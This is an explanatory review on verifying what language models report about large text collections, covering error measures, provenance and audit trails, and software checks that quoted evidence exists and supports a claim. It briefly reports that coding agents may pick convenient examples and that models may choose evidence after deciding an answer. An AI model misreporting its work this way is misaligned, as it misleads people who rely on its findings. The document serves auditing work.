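# Checking what language models report about a dataset without expert review

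## What is being checked, and why expert labels run short

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now commonly used to read text in bulk. Medical researchers use them to find patients with a given disease in hospital notes, social scientists to find themes in interviews, and companies to sort complaints. The result is usually a short report on the whole collection, covering how many patients had the disease, which themes came up most, or what customers are angry about. The traditional way to check such a report is to have an expert read the same material. But people mostly use a model because no expert has the time, so the check has to work with very little expert reading, or none.

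Most of this work follows the same steps. A model reads one *data point* at a time (a complaint, a note, an interview) and extracts *features*, which are properties it assigns to that data point. Software or another model call then groups or counts the features. Finally, a person, or often the same model, writes up *findings*, which are claims about many data points. Researchers who analyse interviews follow much the same steps but call the features *codes* and the findings *themes*.

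Ketchem, Vurgun and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, built such a pipeline for eosinophilic esophagitis, an allergic disease of the gullet. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, read pathology reports and clinic notes and extracted features such as trouble swallowing and the number of eosinophils (a kind of white blood cell) per microscope field. A fixed rule then diagnosed the disease in patients who had either a documented history of it or at least 15 eosinophils per field together with symptoms. The team also had the model diagnose patients directly from the text, and ran that version on 580 further patients. It identified 158 cases, the hospital's diagnosis codes identified 173, and at least one of the two methods identified 203. Nobody had labelled these patients by hand, so we can't tell from the counts alone which is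 closest to the true number.

### An example with known answers

Suppose a model reads 10,000 customer complaints and flags the ones that report a double charge, where a customer pays twice for one purchase. It flags 3,000. In truth 2,000 complaints report a double charge, and the model caught 1,800 of them. (The example is invented, which is the only reason anyone knows the true figures.)

| | Reports a double charge | Does not | Total |
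| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 6,800 | 7,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

The standard measures all come from this table:

- *Precision* is the share of flags that are right: 1,800 / 3,000 = 60%.
- *Recall*, which medical papers call *sensitivity*, is the share of true cases that the model flags: 1,800 / 2,000 = 90%.
- *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that the model leaves alone: 6,800 / 8,000 = 85%.
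- *Prevalence* is the true share of complaints that have the feature: 2,000 / 10,000 = 20%. The model's count implies 30%.

Even with a specificity of 85%, two flags in five are wrong, because non-cases outnumber cases four to one and a 15% error rate among them produces 1,200 bad flags. Precision is much lower for rarer features. If only 200 of the 10,000 complaints reported a double charge, a model with the same recall and specificity would flag 180 of them along with 1,470 others, and precision would fall to about 11%. The inflated count is easier to correct than the individual flags, since a modest number of trusted labels allows a statistical correction.

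Overall agreement is even less helpful. The model is right about 8,600 of the 10,000 complaints, or 86%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 80%. The same problem occurs with real data. In *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* (Hill, Dahil and colleagues, 2026), three model-based tools applied ten predefined codes to a focus-group transcript, making 1,240 yes-or-no decisions each. The tools agreed with an expert panel on 93.5% of decisions, but their sensitivity averaged only 0.30. The codes applied on average to 7.8% of the segments, so a coder who never assigned any code would have agreed with the panel about 92% of the time. Human analysts who couldn't see the panel's answers had similar results, with 92.7% agreement and a sensitivity of 0.34.

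### Four questions that people run together

"Is the report right?" breaks down into at least four questions, and the complaints example can fail on any of them separately.

1. Does the cited evidence exist? The model flags a complaint and quotes the words "you billed me twice" from it, but the complaint contains no such words.
2. Does the evidence support the feature? The complaint really does contain "I paid £40 in March and £40 in April", but that is a monthly subscription and the customer is unhappy about the price.
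3. Did the model miss cases? A customer writes that "the same £40 left my account two times", and the model leaves the complaint unflagged. It is one of the 200 true cases that the model missed.
4. Does the finding follow from the features? The final report concludes that 30% of the company's customers paid twice. The flags describe complaints, and most customers never write one, so this would be wrong even if every flag were right.

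These checks take quite different amounts of work. A text search can settle whether a quotation exists. To judge support, someone has to read the quoted passage (the *evidence span*), but nothing else. Looking for missed cases means reading complaints the model didn't flag, and with 200 misses among 7,000 unflagged complaints, a reader would go through about 35 to find each one. Checking whether the finding follows from the features mostly takes logic and knowledge of how the company collected the data.

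Published error rates often combine these questions. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, tested Microsoft's Copilot on five health datasets in September 2024 and found that on average 58% of its quotations were not in the data. About a year later, Hill and colleagues tested tools including ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet and reported a "hallucination" rate of 1.2%. Models probably improved a lot in between, but the two teams also measured different things. Jowsey and colleagues counted as fabricated only quotations that they could not find in the source, while Hill and colleagues also counted real quotations that did not support the code. The 1.2% also doesn't measure missed passages. It comes from a task in which the tools devised their own codes. When the tools were given codes for the same transcript, they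 missed about 70% of what the panel had marked.

### What an expert label costs

A *trusted label* is a decision by an expert or careful human reader that serves as the reference for judging the model. The price varies widely with the feature being labeled. At the low end, *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes* (2025) had research assistants decide whether a patient had been living in a care home. Each note took them 2.5 minutes and cost $0.63 to $0.83, compared with about $0.03 for the model. At that rate, a person could read all 10,000 complaints in roughly 420 hours for under $8,500, which a company might be willing to pay if it cared about the answer.

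Expert labels run short when the judgement takes a specialist. Ketchem and colleagues estimate that a trained clinician needs 15 to 20 minutes per patient record, or 2,500 to 3,300 hours for 10,000 records. In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell, Codella and colleagues (2025) had 13 oncologists trace 121 lung-cancer patients through the official treatment guidelines, which took more than 130 hours. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) notes that computing time can be scaled up in a way that physician time cannot. Labels also don't transfer between features. Labels showing which of 500 complaints mention double charges can't be used to count how many mention rude staff, and an exploratory analysis may produce dozens of features that nobody thought of beforehand, each needing its own labels.

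One expert's opinion is also not enough, because experts can disagree. In the focus-group study, the two researchers who prepared the reference coding agreed on 99% of decisions before they discussed their differences, but the second was reviewing the first one's work. The two analysts who coded the transcript without seeing the reference coding reached a kappa of only 0.25 and 0.42 against the final version (kappa measures agreement beyond chance; 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect). Some of that disagreement is probably error, and some is legitimate difference in interpretation. People would probably agree much more often on a feature as concrete as a double charge.

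"Without expert review" covers a range of situations, the most extreme of which is having no labels at all. Unell and colleagues tried to score models in that setting by replacing expert answers with synthetic patient notes, or with real notes on which repeated model answers agreed. The resulting scores correlated well with the expert-based ones (0.88), but the team could only calculate that figure because they had 121 expert-labelled patients to compare against. Anyone applying the method to a new kind of data has to assume that the correlation still holds.

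Ketchem and colleagues had only 300 hand-reviewed patients, and used 200 to develop the method and 100 to test it. The model's direct diagnosis caught 27 of the 36 test patients who had the disease, a recall of 75% with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 89%. It raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100%. A few hundred labels can show that a model misses a serious share of cases, but they leave the size of that share quite uncertain.

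When expert labels aren't available, the usual substitute is an *LLM judge*, a language model that decides whether an output is correct or supported, because it is cheaper. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians took an average of 17.7 minutes to write each scoring rubric, at a cost of about $29.50, while a model wrote one for about two cents. An LLM judge makes errors of its own, so its verdict doesn't count as a trusted label.

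### Where the ideas of provenance and support come from

People were working on parts of this problem before language models existed. Qualitative researchers, whose findings depend heavily on one person's reading of interviews, borrowed the *audit trail* from accounting, where an independent auditor checks a firm's books for error or fraud. Carcary (2009), in *The Research Audit Trial*, traces the practice to Lincoln and Guba, who in 1985 listed six kinds of record to keep: raw data, notes on reducing and analysing it, the products of synthesis, notes on process, material about the researcher's intentions, and early development work. A second person could use these records to follow the researcher's decisions and judge whether the findings rest on the data. Carcary adds that researchers recommend audit trails in theory but rarely keep them. How much a trail proves is also disputed, and *Expert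 Qualitative Researchers and the Use of Audit Trails* describes the credibility of qualitative findings as "a contested area".

Database researchers developed a more exact notion called *provenance*, which is the record, or the inferred set, of source data behind a result. In *Why and Where*, Buneman and Tan use the word for both the origin of a piece of data and the steps that brought it into the database. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains the main kinds using the example of a travel website with a table of agencies and a table of tours. One query returns the name and phone number of every agency that runs boat tours. The results include BayTours, which runs two boat tours.

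- *Why-provenance* lists the sets of records that would each be enough to put BayTours in the answer. There are two such "witnesses": the agency's own record *a* with the first boat tour *b*₁, or *a* with the second boat tour *b*₂.
- *How-provenance* also records how they combine, as a polynomial: *a*·*b*₁ + *a*·*b*₂, with multiplication for records that the query uses together and addition for alternatives.
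- *Where-provenance* gives the exact cell from which the query copied the phone number.

The count of 3,000 flagged complaints has provenance in this strict sense because it comes from a query over 3,000 identifiable rows. A query is a formal expression, so one can compute which records its answer depends on. An individual flag lacks this provenance because the model's reading of a complaint isn't a formal expression. Linking the flag to a passage requires either the model's own citation or experiments on the model.

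*PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, widened the record to include processes and people. It describes entities, the activities that use and produce them, and the agents responsible for them. In the running example, the complaint and the flag are entities, the extraction run is an activity, and the model and the analyst who launched it are agents. The standard also warns that a painting does not derive from paint that was mixed but never reached the canvas, even though the painter used it. Similarly, a complaint can be in a model's prompt without affecting the output.

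*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard test for whether a passage supports a claim in generated text. A statement *s* is "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies some part *P* of a body of text along with it, and a generic hearer would accept, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The statement must first make sense by itself, so "He was 25 years old" has to be expanded to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A passage that gives only Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date then passes, because the hearer can work out his age from the two dates.

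*Support* applies the same idea to features: a passage supports a feature if someone who read only that passage would accept the feature. The passage itself does not have to be true. "According to this complaint, the company charged the customer twice" is correct even if the customer misread a bank statement, so the feature in the example is "reports a double charge" rather than "suffered a double charge".

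Researchers still have not settled on a vocabulary. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, by Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, reviews 134 papers on generating text with evidence. The papers describe closely related work as citing (75% of papers), attributing (62%) or quoting (13%), and some use several of these terms. The review counts 300 evaluation metrics, but only two evaluation frameworks that more than one study had used. It also distinguishes between whether sources can support a text, whether the text cites the right sources, and whether the text is correct. Most of the systems cite whole documents or paragraphs, and only 12% of the papers deal with individual sentences, so a person checking a claim often still has to search for the relevant line.

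The same word can even refer to different things. W3C uses "attribution" to mean ascribing a thing to whoever made it. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, mostly uses "provenance" for the data that went into training a model. That kind of provenance doesn't help in finding the complaint behind a flag.

Evaluation methods also vary in thematic analysis. *Thematic Analysis of Unstructured Clinical Transcripts with Large Language Models* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 studies and found no universally accepted gold standard. About 40% of the studies relied on human qualitative review, and 27% on automatic scores of how closely the model's themes resemble human-written ones. Those scores require a human analysis for comparison, and a theme can closely resemble a human one even when the quotations under it are wrong.

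## Recording a trail from each finding back to the data

The pipeline has to record its audit trail while it runs. Suppose an analyst reads that 3,000 of the 10,000 complaints report a double charge and wants to trace that number back to the 3,000 complaints and the words in each that support the flag. She can't do this if the pipeline kept only the final report. Running the model again doesn't help much, because it may flag a somewhat different set, and the provider may have withdrawn the old version.

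Besides the origin of each complaint, the trail has to cover how the data changed over time, which Hohensinner and colleagues call *data lineage*. If software cleans, splits or translates a complaint before the model reads it, the analyst needs the original text and a record of the changes.

### What to store at each step

Every complaint needs an identifier that never changes. Row numbers are a poor choice because they change when someone sorts the spreadsheet or deletes a duplicate. Flags, groups and findings need identifiers too, so that each record can include the identifiers of the records it came from.

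An identifier shows which complaint the model read but not the exact wording, which could change later if a company redacts card numbers or fixes the encoding of accented letters. To identify the wording, the pipeline can store a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a function such as SHA-256 computes from the text. Changing a single character changes the hash, so anyone who holds the text can recompute the hash and confirm that their copy is the version the model read. The pipeline also has to keep a copy of the text, because nobody can recover it from the hash.

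W3C's standard for annotating web documents offers two ways to identify the evidence span. One stores the passage's start and end positions, counting characters from zero and excluding the character at the end position. The other stores a copy of the passage with a little of the text before and after it, which helps when the same words occur twice. Positions take less space, but W3C calls them "very brittle" because any edit to the document can shift them, and it recommends also recording the state of the source. Storing both the positions and the copy takes little extra space and lets software check that they match.

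For each model call, the pipeline should keep the exact model version, the settings, the full prompt and the raw reply. People probably most often lose the decisions made between calls. If an analyst merges the labels "billed twice" and "duplicate payment", the trail should include the old labels, the new one, who merged them and why. The pipeline should also record which complaints it skipped and why. Otherwise "not flagged" could mean that the model read the complaint and found nothing, or that the call failed and nobody noticed. The 7,000 unflagged complaints need records as much as the flagged ones, because the 200 missed cases are among them.

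### The record for one complaint

One of the 10,000 complaints reads: "I bought a £40 kettle on 3 May and you took the payment twice. Please refund one of them." A complete record might look like this (the names and hashes are as invented as the complaint):

| Field | Stored value |
| --- | --- |
| Complaint | C-04417; the customer typed it into the web form |
| Source text | Archived copy, SHA-256 hash 7d1e…a90c |
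| Preparation | Cleaning script v3 removed HTML tags; nothing else changed |
| Extraction run | R-12, 2 October 2026, finished without error |
| Model | reader-model-2026-08-14, temperature 0 |
| Prompt | double-charge-v5, hash 41bb…07de; complaint text only, no customer history |
| Raw reply | Full text, unedited, in R-12/C-04417 |
| Feature | F-04417: "reports a double charge" = yes |
| Evidence span | "you took the payment twice", characters 35 to 61 |
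| Text around the span | Before: "on 3 May and "; after: ". Please refund" |
| Location check | Passed: characters 35 to 61 match the quotation |
| Grouping | Run R-13 put F-04417 in G-07, "duplicate payment, unclear"; analyst JP merged G-07 into G-03, "cause not stated", on 3 October because the two overlapped |
| Exclusion | None |
| Used in | Finding N-01, "3,000 complaints report a double charge", through query Q-01 |
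| Human review | None |

A stranger can start from finding N-01, run query Q-01 to get 3,000 flag identifiers, open F-04417, fetch the complaint, confirm its hash and read characters 35 to 61. These positions count Unicode code points, as in W3C's standard. The "£" earlier in the complaint is one code point but takes two bytes in the common UTF-8 encoding, so a program that treated 35 and 61 as byte positions would return " you took the payment twic".

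Some fields in this record are more reliable than others. Ordinary software writes the complaint's identifier, the hash and the prompt, so they are right as long as the software works. The model supplies the evidence span. It may generate a "yes" first and then select a passage that fits, so the span shows readers where to look for support but doesn't establish what caused the flag.

### Plans, steps and message numbers

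Much of the tooling for such trails comes from people who study transcripts of AI agents, which are logs of everything an agent wrote and did during a task. Coding agents now often do this analysis. *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), from Transluce, the AI research organisation that makes the transcript-analysis tool Docent, warns that a coding agent may parse data incorrectly or pick convenient examples, and that readers can't tell from the final output. The agent's own log contains the important decisions, but they are mixed in with hundreds of lines of other material.

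An analysis plan is a short Python script with two kinds of steps. Query steps use a variant of SQL, the standard database language, to select, join or count records. Reading steps send the resulting rows to a language model. Query steps are deterministic, so a checker can repeat one and expect the same answer. Only the reading steps rely on a model's judgement.

Transluce's *Analysis Plans* works through an example with four steps:

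1. A query selects 100 transcripts.
2. A reading step makes 100 model calls, one for each transcript, and each call summarises the agent's mistakes.
3. A query gathers the 100 summaries into a single row.
4. A reading step makes one model call, which sees all the summaries and sorts the mistakes into 5 to 10 categories.

Each step refers to the earlier ones it uses, so Docent can work out a dependency graph and run the steps in order. The user can review the plan and require approval before any reading step runs. Docent identifies each step by a hash of its inputs and configuration, and unchanged steps reuse their stored results when someone reruns the script. According to Transluce's *Reading Steps*, even changing which metadata the model sees gives the step a new hash. This makes it hard to confuse results from two versions of a prompt. But a rerun with identical results doesn't show whether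 the model would give the same answer twice, because Docent didn't query the model again.

Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* describes how Inspect Scout, the lab's transcript-scanning library, links an answer to its evidence. Before the model sees a transcript, Scout numbers the messages with markers such as [M1] and [M2] and keeps a table matching each number to its original message. The model cites these numbers in its explanation, and Scout looks them up. If the transcript is too long for one prompt, Scout splits it and continues the numbering across segments, so that [M57] always refers to the same message. Readers can click a number in the results to open the original message. The model only has to copy a short number, and though it can still copy the wrong one, every number that Scout resolves leads to a real message.

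Meridian Labs' *Results* lists what Scout stores with each answer, including the transcript's identifier and file location, the scanner's source file and parameters, the input, the model's explanation, the referenced messages and any error. Readers also need the settings to interpret a negative result. By default, Scout leaves system messages, which hold an agent's standing instructions, out of the prompt. If a scan with this default finds that nobody told an agent to leave a folder alone, a reader needs to know that the model wasn't given the instructions where such a rule would normally be.

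### Refusing claims that have no source

A pipeline can also reject any finding that it can't trace back to the data. Rosing (2026), in *Warranted Extraction*, proposes this for health insurers' policy documents, from which a model extracts the criteria for covering a treatment. Rosing treats the model as an "untrusted proposer". Before anyone can query a proposed criterion, a separate, deterministic program must find its evidence, word for word, in a copy of the document identified by its hash. A user who doubts the criterion can repeat the check without trusting the model, its vendor or the operator. In the complaints example, this check would reject a flag that quotes words the complaint doesn't contain.

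People can work under the same rule. In *A Semantic Model of Genetic Evidence* (2026), curators and a model both annotated genetics papers, and software rejected any annotation unless every assertion in it had a page number and a short phrase from the source. All 95 assertions from the six pilot papers therefore had both. The reviewer of the model's drafts, an expert in genomic data curation rather than genetics, checked whether the annotations matched the papers but did not assess the science.

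*Stage–Audit* (Shen, 2026) applies the idea to tables that a model assembles from several Wikipedia pages. The risk is that the model reproduces a row from its training data and attaches a plausible page to it afterwards. One model, the curator, therefore proposes the rows and must give a page and a location within it for each one. A second model call, the auditor, can only add findings to a separate list, not edit the table. Megagon Labs, where Shen works, explains that if one agent both wrote the table and silently repaired it, the errors would disappear from the record.

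Several of the auditor's 12 checks cover the table as a whole. In an example about rivers over 1,000 km that cross national borders, the curator supplied 31 rows, all with locations. The auditor noted two problems that a check of single rows would have missed: the pages implied 33 rows, and the Ural's continent was ambiguous because the river runs through both Europe and Asia.

Shen tested Stage–Audit on 51 questions with GPT-5.4. Of the pages the curator used, 51% were correct, against 36% with a plain prompt. Stage–Audit did slightly worse than the plain prompt on the rows themselves, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.53 against 0.59. A model answering purely from memory did best, at 0.62. Shen expected this because the gate discards remembered rows even when they are correct. With the older Llama 3.3 70B, the improvement in finding pages almost disappeared. The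 experiment tested only part of the protocol, leaving out human approval and the rounds of repair.

Shen writes that "the gate does not certify truth", and this holds for trails in general. A trail proves how somebody produced a result, but not that the result is right. All 1,200 wrong flags in the complaints example could have flawless records. The customer who wrote "I paid £40 in March and £40 in April" was describing a subscription, so the flag is wrong even though those words appear at the recorded positions in a file with a matching hash. The trail makes the mistake quick to find, because a reader can open the span and reject the flag in a few seconds.

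*Deep Academic Survey* (2026), which describes a system for writing literature reviews, includes a small measurement of this gap. All 200 source pointers the team sampled led to a real document. The team then had two separate model instances compare 20 of the system's records with their sources, and one of them flagged unsupported content in three parts of those records. The exact number doesn't mean much because the auditors were also models, but the records did contain errors even though every sampled pointer led to a real document.

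A trail also can't lead anyone to what the model left out, because the 200 missed complaints have no flags to trace. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a well-known archive of time-series datasets, partly addresses this by using two agents. The first drafts each entry, quoting the key sentence with its location, and is forbidden to fill fields from prior knowledge. The second reads all the references before it looks at the draft, since it would have little chance of finding omissions if it only followed the draft's citations. For each decisive claim, it records whether it confirmed the quote, found a mismatch, found nothing, found a contradiction, or found something that the draft omitted. The human authors then settle disagreements and low-confidence verdicts.

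### A consultation and a set of interviews

The European Commission received 4,325 responses when it asked the public about its planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection law. In *Traceable by Design*, published in August 2026, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues processed 4,322 of them with GPT-5 nano, a small model. The model produced 15,368 topic annotations supported by 20,951 quotes, 99.1% of which matched the source text exactly or closely. A reader of the public dashboard can go from a topic to its quotes, and from each quote to the paragraph and submission it came from.

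Most responses were short texts from a web form, but some came with PDF attachments, which software processed in stages. It converted the pages to text, removed headers and page numbers, split the text into paragraphs and scored each paragraph by its length and its mix of letters and digits. Only the paragraphs that passed went to the model. Each stage wrote a new file and left its input untouched, and the pipeline logged every skipped paragraph with a reason. Bertaglia and colleagues report that the scoring works badly on tables, itemised recommendations and short formulaic statements, which could easily include a trade association's list of demands. With the log, someone can sample the skipped paragraphs and see what was lost.

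Converting the pages to text is less reliable. When software reads a two-column page straight across, it scrambles the sentences, and a quote can match the scrambled text perfectly. The team considers these early stages the main bottleneck, and no later prompt can repair their errors. A trail for such documents therefore has to go back to the image of the page.

Grouping also changed the results a great deal. The model could create topics beyond the seven the team had defined, and because it read each paragraph separately, it created 1,458 labels, including "Payment Processor Censorship", "Payment Processor Gatekeeping" and "Payment Processor Pressure". Similarity scores, automatic clustering and some manual review reduced these to 224. Deciding whether censorship and gatekeeping are the same complaint is partly a political judgement, so it helps that the dashboard shows the labels before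 and after merging.

Even a careful trail can have gaps and inconsistencies. The team's diagram of the pipeline shows 259 PDF documents and 4,066 web-form texts, which add up to the 4,325 responses received, not the 4,322 processed. The difference is trivial here, but any pipeline can easily include an automatic check that inputs, exclusions and outputs add up. The published record for each annotation also lacks a source hash and character positions, although the paragraph's identifier and full text largely make up for that. The team still lists a systematic evaluation of whether the topics are right as future work.

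Interview studies involve many more grouping decisions. Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Thematic Analysis for Clinical Qualitative Data*, built a system that extracts quotes, assigns codes to them, and groups the codes into subthemes and the subthemes into themes. Every item at every level has a permanent identifier, so a reader can trace a theme such as "Communication challenges in healthcare" back to, for example, quote 47 in turn 15 of the third transcript.

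The system also keeps a ledger of actions. Each entry records the agent's role, the kind of action (create, merge, split, revise, move or delete), the identifiers of the inputs and outputs, a justification and the time. A reader can follow the entries to see how a theme developed over several rounds. Deletions are probably the most useful entries, since the system drops rare codes that don't fit under a broader one, and a rare code may describe the only patient with an unusual problem. The justifications deserve less trust than the identifiers because a model wrote them about its own actions. Yi and colleagues evaluated the quality of the codes and how closely the themes resembled human ones. None of their three research questions covers whether people catch more errors when they have the ledger.

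### When one summary feeds another

Analyses of large collections nearly always take several model calls, and the trail tends to break between them. Transluce writes that "Citations only reach as far as the prompt." In its four-step example, the prompt for the last call contains 100 summaries and no transcripts, so the model can cite the 17th summary but not the message that summary describes. If the instructions required a message number, the model could only copy one from a summary or make one up.

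The same thing can happen within a single long transcript. When Inspect Scout splits a transcript into segments, it has to combine their answers. For a yes-or-no question, a fixed rule can return "yes" if the answer for any segment was "yes", and a reader can trace the result to that segment. Scout can also have a model write the combined answer, but that model works from the segments' answers and explanations rather than from the messages themselves.

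One call summarises each of the 3,000 flagged complaints in a sentence, another sorts the summaries by cause, and the last writes that "about a third of double charges followed a failed payment". If the sorting call returned only group names and descriptions, nobody can tell which complaints make up that third.

The simplest fix is to have the sorting call return the flag identifiers in each group. Software can then confirm that all 3,000 appear exactly once and that none is invented, and a query can count them. If the failed-payment group holds 1,050 identifiers, the finding is 35%, and it has provenance in the database sense. But models may drop or repeat items when copying thousands of identifiers. A more reliable method uses the first sorting call only to propose group names, then makes a separate call for each complaint to pick one name from that fixed list. Analysis plans allow this,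 since a script can make the category names from one reading step the only permitted answers in the next. This takes 3,000 more calls, but each assignment has its own stored row, and the model can cite the customer's words directly because it reads the original complaint when making the assignment.

With either method, every record lists its parents, so software can trace a finding back through the query, the group assignments, the flags and the evidence spans. The builder of the pipeline has to set up these links. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) presents a tool that infers which source text a model's output is based on, but only within a single call, and leaves longer workflows to future work.

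A finding can have a complete chain of links back to the data without being supported by it. Suppose a customer writes, "I think you may have taken £40 twice, my bank is looking into it." The summary reads "possible duplicate payment", the group is named "Duplicate payments", and the report states that the company charged these customers twice. Someone who compared each step only with the one before might accept all of them, yet the complaint doesn't support the report's claim. Errors also accumulate, so if each of three links holds 95% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole chain holds about 86% of the time. A checker should therefore compare the final claim with the original span, and use the intermediate summaries only to find that span.

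### When a model wrote the source text

Sometimes the trail ends at text that a model wrote. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) describes a database of 5.5 million facts about some 410,000 tropical plants, aquatic species and exotic pets, such as their preferred temperature or whether they are poisonous to pets. Xiaomi's MiMo model extracted these facts from an online encyclopedia whose text a Qwen model had written.

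Nearly every row in the database has a quote, the section it came from, the model version, the time, a confidence label and the model's stated reasoning. Extraction with a new model version adds rows without replacing the old ones, so the database contains more than one version of 2,064 facts. The values differ for 546 of these, mostly in wording or list order. A separate log covers every attempt, keeps the model's raw replies and distinguishes several reasons for an empty cell. Of 10.8 million possible values, the model abstained on 37%, and the software rejected another 9% because it couldn't find the quote in the source.

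The raw replies could help explain why 10% of the stored quotes (536,231) didn't turn up when Wang later searched for them in the encyclopedia's text. That filter should have kept out every quote that isn't in the text. Wang explains that some of the missing quotes came from a separate summary card and that the search mishandles quotation marks. The card accounts for at most 246,041 of them, and Wang doesn't say how many the search missed because of quotation marks.

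Wang divides trust in the data into two "hops". In the first, the Qwen model writes the encyclopedia from catalogues. In the second, MiMo extracts values from the encyclopedia. All the quotes and checks concern the second hop. Wang read 100 sampled rows and judged that the quote supported the value in every one. That is encouraging evidence about the extraction, though Wang was the only rater, but it doesn't show whether the encyclopedia is right. If the Qwen model wrongly wrote that a plant is harmless to cats, MiMo would extract the error accurately, and the trail back to the encyclopedia would be intact. Suppose 90% of the encyclopedia's statements about toxicity are true and MiMo extracts 99% of them correctly. About 89% of the extracted values would then be right, and better extraction could raise that only to 90%. Wang also read 50 rows on toxicity and accepted all of them as matching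 the species' biology, but has put off a full comparison with outside authorities. At publication, every row in the database was still marked "pending" in the formal review queue, including the rows on toxicity, which carry a warning that they are for information only.

The same split can appear in the complaints data without anyone planning it. If some of the 10,000 complaints began as phone calls and a model wrote the call notes, an exact match between a flag's quotation and the note confirms only what the note contains, and the customer may have put it differently. The record for C-04417 therefore includes who typed the text. For a call, the record should name the model that wrote the note and link to the recording.

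## Checking that quoted evidence exists and supports the feature

In the record for complaint C-04417, software confirmed that the quoted words are in the complaint, but nobody checked whether they support the feature. A company with 3,000 flags will want to automate both checks.

In *SafePassage*, Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe a pipeline that checks quoted evidence without access to the model's internals. They call a snippet a "safe passage" if it exists in the document and supports the extracted information. The extracting model has to copy a passage along with each feature. A program looks for the passage in the document and rejects the feature if it finds no close match. A scoring model then checks whether the passage supports the feature.

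### Finding the quotation in the source

Searching for the exact string rejects many genuine quotations because models don't copy perfectly. Even the best models that Barrow and colleagues tested failed an exact match on 5 to 10% of passages, and Llama 4 Scout altered 42% of them. The documents were scans, and many of the changes were corrections, such as writing "October 2007" where the scanning software had produced "o ctober 2007". Models also fixed spelling and capitals, turned "chamb ers" into the French "chambres", and inserted or dropped words. In one document the date of a hearing appeared as "february 2, 2012 july 24, 2012", and the model's copy left out the February date.

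Newer models can copy text much more accurately. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 99.5% of Claude Opus 5's quotations matched the source character for character, but only 45% of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's did.

A program can remove harmless differences before it searches for a quotation, for example by converting both texts to lower case, collapsing repeated spaces and treating curly and straight quotation marks as the same. Rogic, Mancarci and colleagues (2026), in *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines*, went further and kept only letters and digits. More than 98% of the quotations from each of four models then matched. But stripping punctuation also removes decimal points, so "£4.00" and "£400" become the same string.

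Quotations with ellipses need a separate rule. In *VetScore* (2026), a study of veterinary question answering, 80% of GPT-5.4's excerpts matched the source exactly and 95% matched approximately. The difference arose largely because the model often shortened passages with an ellipsis. Zhang and colleagues accept such a quotation if the pieces on either side of the ellipsis appear in the source in the same order, ignoring pieces under ten characters. This rule is sensible for long passages, but "the company did … charge me twice" would also pass if the complaint reads "the company did not charge me twice".

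To tolerate small differences of any kind, Barrow and colleagues use the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find similar stretches in two molecular sequences. It compares the model's passage with the document character by character, allows for mismatches and gaps, and picks the stretch that fits best. If that stretch is *L* characters long and *M* of them match, the alignment score is

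*s* = *M* / *L*

In their worked example, the stretch has 35 characters, of which 31 match, so *s* = 31/35 = 0.886. The pipeline keeps a feature if its passage scores at least 0.6. This threshold is low, since the passage would still pass if 14 of the 35 characters differed.

### What a loose match lets through

The score gives every character the same weight, regardless of its effect on the meaning. The phrase "the company did not charge me twice" has 35 characters. If a model copies it as "the company did charge me twice", 31 characters match, four are missing (the word "not" and a space), and *s* is again 0.886. A single wrong digit in a quotation of that length gives 34/35, or 0.97. A threshold strict enough to reject these errors would also reject genuine quotations with one scanning error.

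The algorithm can also leave out the part of a quotation that doesn't match the source. Suppose a customer writes "I paid £40 in March and £40 in April", and the model's copy ends in "March" instead of "April", which makes a subscription look like a double charge. With the usual penalties for mismatches, the best alignment stops just before the last word, and everything in it matches, so *s* = 1. A program should therefore also check how much of the quotation the alignment covers.

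Barrow and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the scorer the document's own text instead of the model's copy, so the scorer sees the word "not". In the subscription example, the aligned text is missing its last word, so the program should extend it to the end of the sentence. Any pipeline that accepts inexact matches should probably do both and also show human reviewers the document's text.

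A threshold set for one tool doesn't apply to another. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for judging whether research papers are new, also uses a threshold of 0.6, but it compares words and starts from the ratio 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching words and *T* is the total number of words in both texts. The quotation with the missing "not" scores 12/13, or 0.92, by that ratio.

The practical way to choose a similarity threshold is to try several on a sample. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) did this with the titles of 115 citations. At 80% similarity, 24 invented citations passed. Raising the threshold to 90% cut that to eight but increased the number of genuine citations that failed from one to three. At 95%, the check recognised only 82% of the genuine ones. Titles aren't quotations, so 90% isn't a general recommendation, but testing thresholds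 this way takes little time and no expertise in the subject.

Quoted evidence often fails to match its source because of errors in the file's text rather than errors by the model. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), 7.7% of evidence passages failed an 80% match against the text of the papers. The failure rate was 1.4% without the passages from tables and figures, which software often garbles when it converts a PDF to text.

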